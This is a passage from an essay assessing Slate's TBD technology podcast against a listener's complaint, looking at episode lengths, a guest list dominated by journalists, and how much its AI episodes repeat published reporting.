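Four of the nine are mainly about AI, and seven of the ten guests are journalists, three of whom write for the New York Times. This is relevant to a complaint by a listener who reviewed Slate's technology podcasts on Apple in or before April 2024. The listener felt that TBD promised deep dives but delivered less than 20 minutes of surface-level reporting without the advertisements, and wrote that its AI episodes mostly summarised what the New York Times and others had already published.

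The point about length was partly fair. According to Slate, eight of the 42 full episodes from September 2024 to early February 2025 ran for under 20 minutes, and the median was just under 23. The median in the table is almost 30 minutes, and only one of the four AI episodes is shorter than that. Another feed lists several of the winter 2025 episodes as exactly three and a half minutes longer, so the times given here probably exclude most of the advertising.

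The complaint about repetition fits two of the four AI episodes quite well. Isaac and Marantz discussed subjects they covered for their own publications, whose regular readers would probably have known the outline already. The complaint doesn't fit the other two episodes, because Lee appeared as a legislator and the coding episode was the staff's own experiment.

Interviewing a reporter is useful even when the story is already in print. Hao told O'Leary that she still didn't know why the board had dismissed Altman. OpenAI's employees had never learned the reason either, and only a handful of people could say. She also admitted that she had thought the old board was on Altman's side and had been surprised when it acted. Reporters often leave such doubts out of a finished article, but hearing them helps a listener judge how far to trust the rest of the account. Listeners who never read the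 New Yorker can also get the substance of a long profile in half an hour.

Reporters can't answer for the people they cover, however. The show's launch notice promised interviews with both the people who create the forces shaping the world and those who study them. But none of the guests in the 15 consecutive episodes from early and spring 2026 worked for a company that develops leading AI models.
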